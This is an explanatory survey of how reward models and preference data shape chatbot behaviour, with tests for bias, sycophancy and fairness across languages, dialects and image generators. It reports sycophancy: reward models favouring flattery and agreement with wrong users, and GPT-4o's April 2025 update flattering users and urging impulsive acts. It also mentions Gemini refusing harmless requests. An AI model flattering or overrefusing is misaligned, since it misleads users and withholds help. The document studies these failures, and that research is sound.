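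Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and left out which criterion applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. One of the new models did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

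The improvement came from judging answers by their worst likely score, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. This method gives any sizeable group something close to a veto, which may suit safety but could make a chatbot avoid every topic on which people disagree. The test also involved two sets of instructions, not two groups of people with different values.

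The best-known alternative voting rule is the maximal lottery. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of picking would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If one answer beats every other head to head, the rule always picks it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that a model trained this way almost always chose blue, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, so that each colour beat one and lost to another, the model chose each about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on a single colour.

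A maximal lottery respects majorities but doesn't protect minorities. In the example with A, B and C, it would give 40% of people their last choice every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that represents groups in proportion to their size, and shows that this rule is guaranteed to follow the majority's ranking only at one extreme setting. A developer therefore has to choose between following the majority and representing groups proportionally.

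Xiao and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model but replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that an 80/20 split in the scores gives an 80/20 split in the output. Their measure of the mismatch between scores and output fell by 29% for one model and 41% for another. But the method matches the output to the reward model's predictions, which can differ from the raters' actual preferences, as they do for A and B.

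### Disagreement that developers may not want to keep

Keeping every label also keeps mistakes and abuse. If a fifth of raters believe a false claim about a medicine, a chatbot that repeats the claim in a fifth of its answers is dangerous. Ivey and colleagues argue that methods that learn from all labels give too much weight to errors and hostile answers. Their own method can correct for one person's carelessness, but not for a false belief that a whole group shares. For factual questions, developers can check the answer against evidence or use Dawid–Skene, which was designed for questions with a right answer.

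Ratings of abuse are harder to combine, because raters may sincerely consider a slur harmless. Stanford's slides suggest overriding preferences that seriously harm others or were formed under poor conditions, such as fatigue. The slides also warn that "community standards" may just be the dominant group's norms. Majority vote reproduces any prejudice that most raters share. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that a post targets, with fair pay, warnings and mental-health support, because reading such posts can hurt them.

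A developer can also record disagreement without letting the model act on all of it. The dataset can show that a fifth of raters found a slur acceptable, while a written policy still prohibits the model from using it. Other people can then see and challenge that decision, which they can't do if a formula has already removed the dissenting votes. This requires storing each label with an anonymous code for the rater, because individual votes can't be recovered from a majority label. Anyone with these records can still calculate a majority vote later.

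## Testing what a reward model has learned to prefer

A reward model can learn to score answers by features that nobody meant to reward, such as length. A developer can test for this by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the content the same, and comparing the two scores. If people prefer the short version but the reward model gives the padded one a higher score, RLHF will make the chatbot wordier than its users want.

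### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs written by GPT-4o. A language model that adds jargon to an answer may change other things too, so GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

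Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. In the pairs testing vagueness, the models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human preference more than half the time. They scored lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often.

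The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than 50% of the pairs testing jargon. Two judges who chose the jargon version independently, at rates of 47.5% and 20.9%, would disagree on 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The reward models' choices about jargon therefore matched people's no better than unrelated choices would have.

On flattery, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human judgements. The study scores agreement on each pair as 1 if all three raters agree and 2/3 if they split two to one, so three people choosing at random would average 0.75. The raters averaged 0.74 on flattery and 0.72 on length. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 0.86, but the three judges there were the researchers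 themselves, because the questions required technical knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same pairs. The chatbots picked the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these chatbots could have made a flattery problem worse.

### How a small lean in the data grows

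The researchers then looked for the same features in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork. When only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models could have learned their preferences for lists and jargon from these imbalances. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody trained a reward model on a balanced version of the data to see whether the bias disappeared.

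The test can magnify a lean toward jargon as small as 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 54.4% corresponds to a score bonus of ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.176. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon gets the higher score every time, however small the bonus. The test is therefore good at finding small biases, but the percentage of wins does not measure how much a bias will affect the chatbot.

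How much RLHF increases a model's use of jargon depends on the size of the reward model's bonus for jargon and on *w*, the weight on the reward. If the starting model uses jargon in half its answers, a bonus of 0.176 raises the share to 54% when *w* is 1 and to 85% when *w* is 10. The average score difference is worth recording along with the number of wins.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Each new pair taught the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to one with, for example, extra jargon. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often reward models pick the better answer.

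Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement on length fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, also within the margin of error. The researchers attribute those rises to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, so training on them can make a reward model penalise lists even where a list would help.

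### Newer reward models and the opposite mistake

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found signs of overcorrection in widely used reward models. The researchers tested four recent models and an older one from OpenAssistant, which is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. For each school maths problem in a set, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one verbose (about 477 words). A reward model without length bias would pick the concise and verbose correct answers over the incorrect one equally often.

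The DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was verbose, which is the familiar length bias. Several of the newer models did worse in that case, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They even scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

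To test agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right (ideal: 100%) | Agrees when the user is wrong (ideal: 0%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
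| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The best model still agreed with users who were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Flattery explains only part of the DeBERTa result. When the user suggested the right answer, the model rejected it in 40% of cases, even though it had picked that answer without the suggestion, so any change to the prompt may change its answer.

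Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining. Inside a reward model, a long list of numbers, **h**, represents the question and answer. The researchers averaged these lists over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and took the difference between the averages as the feature's direction, **p**, scaled to length 1. They then replaced **h** with

**h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**,

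which removes the part of **h** that points along **p**. If **h** were (3, 4) and **p** were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But no such correction made the models agree less with users who are wrong without also making them agree less with those who are right or causing other problems. The two kinds of agreement seem to share a direction, so the method cannot remove only one of them.

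It also could not remove a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between reward scores and how closely an answer resembled a given model's style averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. Most of these tests used questions with a known right answer, so they provide little evidence about biases in advice or fiction.

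### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT showed what can happen when user ratings enter training in this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

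OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

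A made-up example shows how a new signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose a frank answer gets 2 points from the main signal and 0 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 1 point from the main signal and 2 from user ratings. If user ratings have a share *k* of the total weight, the frank answer scores 2(1 − *k*) and the flattering one scores (1 − *k*) + 2*k*. The flattering answer wins once *k* is more than a third, even though the main signal scores the frank one higher. OpenAI's account does not include the real weights.

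OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company had no specific test for flattery, and a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up was likely to pass. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It has promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

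OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The episode is still consistent with the reward model tests. People in the feature-change study were evenly split on flattery in single answers, so their ratings alone would not have stopped it.

### Preference datasets that contradict each other

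The feature-change test finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search the preference data for others. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time, here about 4 out of 32. They then had a language model describe each feature in words, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length.

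They applied this to seven datasets, and some of the clearest results were these:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 points |
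| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversy | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or an informal tone | +7 points |

Raters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, favoured answers that deflected unethical requests. Voters on Arena, also called LMArena, strongly disfavoured refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the losing answer had typically been right to refuse a toxic request, while the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Jokes and an informal tone make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM.

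Developers often mix such datasets to get more comparisons. If the sources disagree about refusals, the reward model's behaviour will depend partly on how many comparisons each one contributes, and developers may not realise that their mix is a choice about refusals. The disagreement could arise even if the two groups hold the same values, because they saw different prompts and answers. Anthropic's raters also had instructions, while visitors to Arena vote as they like, and some may be trying to get around a model's safety rules.

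The sustainability result is an example of a misleading pattern. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left, so as a group they are unlikely to be hostile to the environment. After looking at the pairs, the researchers concluded that models had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize the subject itself and then give a good answer about recycling a low score.

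Movva and colleagues also tested a repair. They trained a small reward model on Arena votes, and it picked the safe answer in RewardBench 2 only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. After they reversed up to 1,000 votes in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This is a large improvement for such a small change, though the model was still wrong more than half the time. Reversing votes also replaces voters' judgements with those of the researchers, which a developer should disclose.

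### Whose opinions get high scores

Reward models also score statements of opinion, so researchers can compare those scores with surveys. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion polls, scored every possible reply, and turned the scores into shares that add up to 1. For a question with *N* ordered replies, the match with a group of people is

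1 − *D*/(*N* − 1),

where *D* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which opinion would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other.

The seven models differed in how well they matched people overall. On a second set of questions, from PRISM, the best scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73 against all participants together. But the groups they matched better were mostly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on the poll questions. The best-matched groups included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were matched worst.

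That seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots lean towards secular and self-expression values, but the measure may explain part of the difference. A reward model that scores four replies almost equally gives each about 25%. Its match with a group split 30/30/20/20 is 0.93, compared with only 0.65 for a group split 70/20/5/5. Such a model will therefore seem to represent a group well when the group's members disagree with one another. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and several of the models were small and old even then.

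Elle also tested the models with sentences about stereotypes. Two of the seven, UltraRM and the LLM-Blender model, scored stereotyped sentences higher than their opposites in one of the tests, while several others showed no clear pattern. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect on the opinions it favored, and more often than not made them match that group's opinions slightly less. A developer who wants scores that reflect a missing group will probably need ratings from its members.

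### A taste for familiar text

When two answers are equally good, raters may also favour the one that sounds more familiar, a tendency called typicality bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) base this idea on psychology experiments in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read statements to be truer. They also work out how the bias would affect a model trained with RLHF.

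Let *p*(*y*) be the base model's probability of giving answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting, so that 1/β is the weight *w* used earlier. As before, RLHF ideally gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Now suppose that the reward is the answer's true quality, *q*(*y*), plus a bonus for familiarity. A base model gives typical text a high probability, so ln *p*(*y*) can stand for familiarity, with α as the strength of the bias:

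*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α ln *p*(*y*).

Because e^((α/β) ln *p*) equals *p*^(α/β), the result becomes proportional to

*p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*q*(*y*)/β).

The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises the base model's probabilities for them to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If α equals β, the power is 2, and an 80/20 split becomes about 94/6, the same as when sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.5. Training makes this change part of the model, so a developer who also sets the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities again, and the split becomes 99.6/0.4.

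All of this can happen even if raters don't agree with the majority view on anything. If they were choosing between two jokes about coffee, for example, the more familiar joke would still displace the other.

To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score, raters tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5.

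Those values can't be put straight into the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7 and turn an 80/20 split into 99.99/0.01. If the bonus depends on the average per token, the effective α for a 100-token answer is a hundredth as large, so the power is 1.06 and the split becomes 81/19. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

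Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A predictable answer may be clearer or better organized, so raters may have had good reason to find it more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which text sampled to be less predictable was often also less coherent.

Other studies point to training data as a further cause of sameness in models' answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released every training stage, and found that the same sequence of training methods reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A developer could remove those stories without changing anything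 about the raters.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute the idea that models' outputs are bound to be too uniform. On programming problems, some models they tested wrote more varied solutions than people had. Supervised fine-tuning on more human answers moved both the too-uniform and the too-varied models towards the human level of variety. However, they did not test preference data, and they accept that typicality bias could persist however much preference data a developer collects.

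### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model to output a score, so it has tendencies before it learns from any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply.

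In earlier work, a Llama-based reward model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion words, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

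The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, both families had more communion words than agency words among their top ten replies, with 5 versus 0 for Gemma and 3.67 versus 2.33 for Llama.

To find the source, the researchers looked at the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves give to these words. The same split appeared in the chat versions and in the base models, before any training on human ratings. They also ranked all tokens by how strongly they distinguish the two families, using

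½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*),

where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever use. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 50%, the score is 0.3 × ln 5 = 0.48. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of chat models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The study traces the difference to the base models but not to particular texts in their training data.

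Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

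In a further test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones even after 100,000 training examples. Another team's reward models, called GRMs, kept a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities. The experiments cover one-word replies and two kinds of value, so the amount of training needed for longer answers or other values could be quite different.

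The base model can therefore influence the result of RLHF twice, by supplying the starting probabilities *p*(*y*) and by shaping *r*(*y*) through the reward model. If a reward model retains some of its base model's preferences, say δ ln *p*(*y*), and the chatbot starts from the same base, the algebra is the same as for typicality bias. *p*(*y*) is raised to the power 1 + δ/β, even if the raters don't prefer familiar text. (Christian and colleagues write the reward term as e^(β*r*), so their β is 1/β here.) If the two start from different bases, the chatbot picks up some of the preferences of the reward model's base.

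Developers can check for this by training two reward models from different base models on the same comparisons and reading the answers that the two rank most differently. They should also train each one twice with different random settings to see how much the rankings vary by chance. Any difference between the base models beyond this chance variation cannot come from the raters, because both reward models learned from the same people.

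## Testing the finished tool for quality and fairness

A bias in a reward model doesn't always reach a chatbot trained on its scores. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, put 554 questions about countries to Starling, an open reward model. On average, it scored 99.4% of other countries lower than the United States, but the chatbot trained with it did not seem to learn this preference. A developer therefore has to test the finished tool.

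### Accuracy by language and region

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a Yorùbá question about Nigeria, either its Yorùbá is poor or it doesn't know the fact in any language. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed a test that separates the two. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models these questions in the four languages and English, about each of three countries, and compared the answers with official figures. These are the average scores for two of the languages:

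| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or UK. Switching to Yorùbá lowered the Nigeria score by another 9 points, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem by a factor of more than three. That factor is too high, because the Nigeria score was already low and had little room to fall. On the American and British questions, switching to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points. The switch removed a little under half of the correct answers for every country, while asking about Nigeria instead of the US or UK removed 60% of them, so missing knowledge is still the larger problem, but by a smaller factor.

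In a second run, the models were allowed to answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so phrasing the answers was not their only difficulty. They may still have misunderstood some of the questions.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact tested. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, and it correctly answered 97.7% of those on politics, 95.8% of those on culture and 26.0% of those on official statistics. A test covering only capitals and presidents would have overstated the model's accuracy on Africa.

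*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, mostly from local exams. Four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices, than on regional facts that English reference works also cover. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average across languages, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those. A developer building a tool for Ewe speakers should therefore compare models in Ewe rather than by their average across all languages.

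Tests that use different questions for each region can give contradictory results. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts taken from Wikipedia, models did worst on Africa and Asia. But in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B answered 66% of the questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe. The African questions in that set may have been easier. Afolabi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking the same questions about each country.

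### Whether better models close the gaps

Some gaps in accuracy between languages are now small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) used 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had equivalent accuracy in the two languages, within a margin of 5 points. But each model tested got 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions right in only one of the languages. Part of that is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Repeating the questions in one language would show how much of the inconsistency is due to chance.

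Romanou and colleagues found that commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on questions about a region in the original language than in English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and nobody checked every translation, so poor translations could account for some of the difference.

Stronger models have narrowed the accuracy gap between languages more than the gap in accuracy about different places. In the Nigerian study, the three strongest models lost 14% to 35% of their English accuracy when the questions were in Yorùbá, while three other large models lost 67% to 88%. But the three strongest models still scored 66% to 79% on American and British statistics and no higher than 31% on Nigerian ones in any language.

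Other tests give mixed results, even for language alone. Among the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, larger ones were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and other languages. Of the five models tested in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score but also the largest drop in other languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7.

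A chatbot with web search could look up a Nigerian fertility rate instead of recalling it. Afolabi and colleagues recommend giving models access to official tables. If the finished tool includes search, the test should include it too, because users then rely on more than the model's memory.

### Dialect

People who speak the same language can also get different results. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on exam questions rewritten in several varieties of English. On MMLU questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in African American Language and Singaporean English. These figures exaggerate the gap because accuracy on those questions could not have risen, and even a second run in standard English might have produced some wrong answers. The models were also small, such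 as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2B.

A different test checks for prejudice about the speaker. In matched guise experiments, sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners what each speaker is like. Researchers adapt this for a language model by showing it two tweets with the same meaning, one in AAL and one in standard English, and asking about the author. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the best-known study of this kind, by Hofmann and colleagues. Models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned them, but gave negative descriptions when only the dialect hinted at the author's race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. A developer who tested only prompts that name a group would have missed the problem.

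Newer models still show dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated writers of AAL as less educated and less hireable, and their tone as less professional. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 models. The bias grows when a model compares texts in two dialects side by side, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which matters for any tool that ranks job applicants against each other.

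A model can recognise a dialect well but use it less than its speakers do. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best at identifying features of African American Language (AAL), scoring 0.91 out of a possible 1. When it had to continue the conversations, it used less AAL than the other two set-ups, and all three used less than the human speakers. That may be acceptable, since many users may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect.

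### Opinions compared with surveys

A survey records how people's answers to a question vary, so a single answer from a model is not enough for a comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asks each model each question from the European Social Survey 20 times, then compares the answers with those of people from different countries and social backgrounds. Twenty answers still give only a rough estimate of how a model's answers vary.

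The comparison needs to specify a country as well as a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It compares the models' Arabic answers separately with those of respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

A model's opinions can differ from a population's by being too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of answers chooses option *i*, it is

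*C* = Σ *p*ᵢ².

*C*, the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, is 0.5 for a population split 50/50 on a question. If a model splits 94/6 on the same question, its *C* is 0.89, or 1.8 times as high. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on questions from two American surveys and one international survey. For three of the models, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were considerably more repetitive than people's.

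The collision probability doesn't show which opinion a model favours. If 80% of people say yes and 80% of a model's answers say no, the ratio is exactly 1. Ryan and colleagues used a measure that does register this, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the people's shares *P* and the model's shares *Q* with their average, *M*:

JSD = ½ Σ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log₂(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ).

The JSD runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. In the example, it is 0.28, so the agreement (1 − JSD) is 0.72.

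Ryan and colleagues tested models before and after they were trained as chatbots, using 245 questions from national surveys in seven countries. Every training procedure increased the models' agreement with American opinion relative to their agreement with opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but caused no clear shift relative to Germany, Brazil or Australia. Those were small models from 2023, but the more recent comparison of 21 models with people in five countries also found that nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

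### Who appears in generated images

Audits of image generators usually request many pictures with a prompt that doesn't specify a person's gender or ethnicity. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown used four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. They used face-analysis software to label each person as a man or a woman, then compared the results with US employment figures.

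On average across the 20 occupations, women hold about 50% of the real jobs but appeared in only 24% of the pictures. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up 1% to 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model. Even the pictures of hair stylists and florists mostly showed men. The share of men rose from 77.0% in the oldest version to 81.0% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The software's labels matched one researcher's on 48 of 50 pictures. This check was small, but it rules out a labeling error large enough to explain the overall gap.

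Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, requested 3,200 pictures from two newer commercial generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Gemini mostly produced women and GPT mostly men, so pooling their results would have hidden both gender biases. Balestri used the companies' programming interfaces directly, and an app that rewrites prompts first could give different results.

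An audit should also check how the tool's pictures portray people. Balestri cites Ghosh and Caliskan, who found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion sexualised women from some non-Western regions and made them look alike, problems that a count of women in the pictures would not reveal.

Stable Diffusion comes close to matching the real workforce for firefighters, but not for scientists. In the United States, 8% of firefighters are women, and the models showed 0% to 6%. Whether a tool should show more women than the workforce has depends on its target population, as with pictures of chief executives. About half of scientists are women, so the common defence that image generators reproduce the real world fails in their case. That defence also can't justify making 96% of people white when the prompt names no country.

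Correcting a skew can also introduce errors. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and of America's founding fathers, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in those roles. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become so restrictive that it refused some harmless requests.

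Developers can use two sets of prompts to catch fairness fixes that make the output less accurate. The first set leaves the person's identity open ("a doctor"), and the test measures the mix of people. In the second set, history or the user's words determine who should appear ("a German soldier in 1943"), and the test measures accuracy. A fix that improves the mix in the first set shouldn't lower accuracy in the second.

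### Variety among answers to an open question

Some prompts have many good answers, and a model that always gives the same one limits what its users see. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write 20,000 stories, with prompts no more specific than "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, a name 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent English novels.

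The collision probability can measure this kind of repetition too. If name *i* appears *c*ᵢ times among *N* characters, the chance that two different characters share a name is

Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)).

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports an average name concentration of 7.3% across 20 models, equivalent to choosing from about 14 equally common names (1/0.073). When the researchers banned the most repeated names, the models started to overuse others, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half. This is a milder version of Gemini's problem, since the pressure for variety made the names less realistic.

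Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested choices between options with no difference in merit. They told seven models to pick at random, 50 times for each of 200 tasks, and calculated a randomness index from the share *p*ᵢ of picks that went to each of *K* options:

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *K*.

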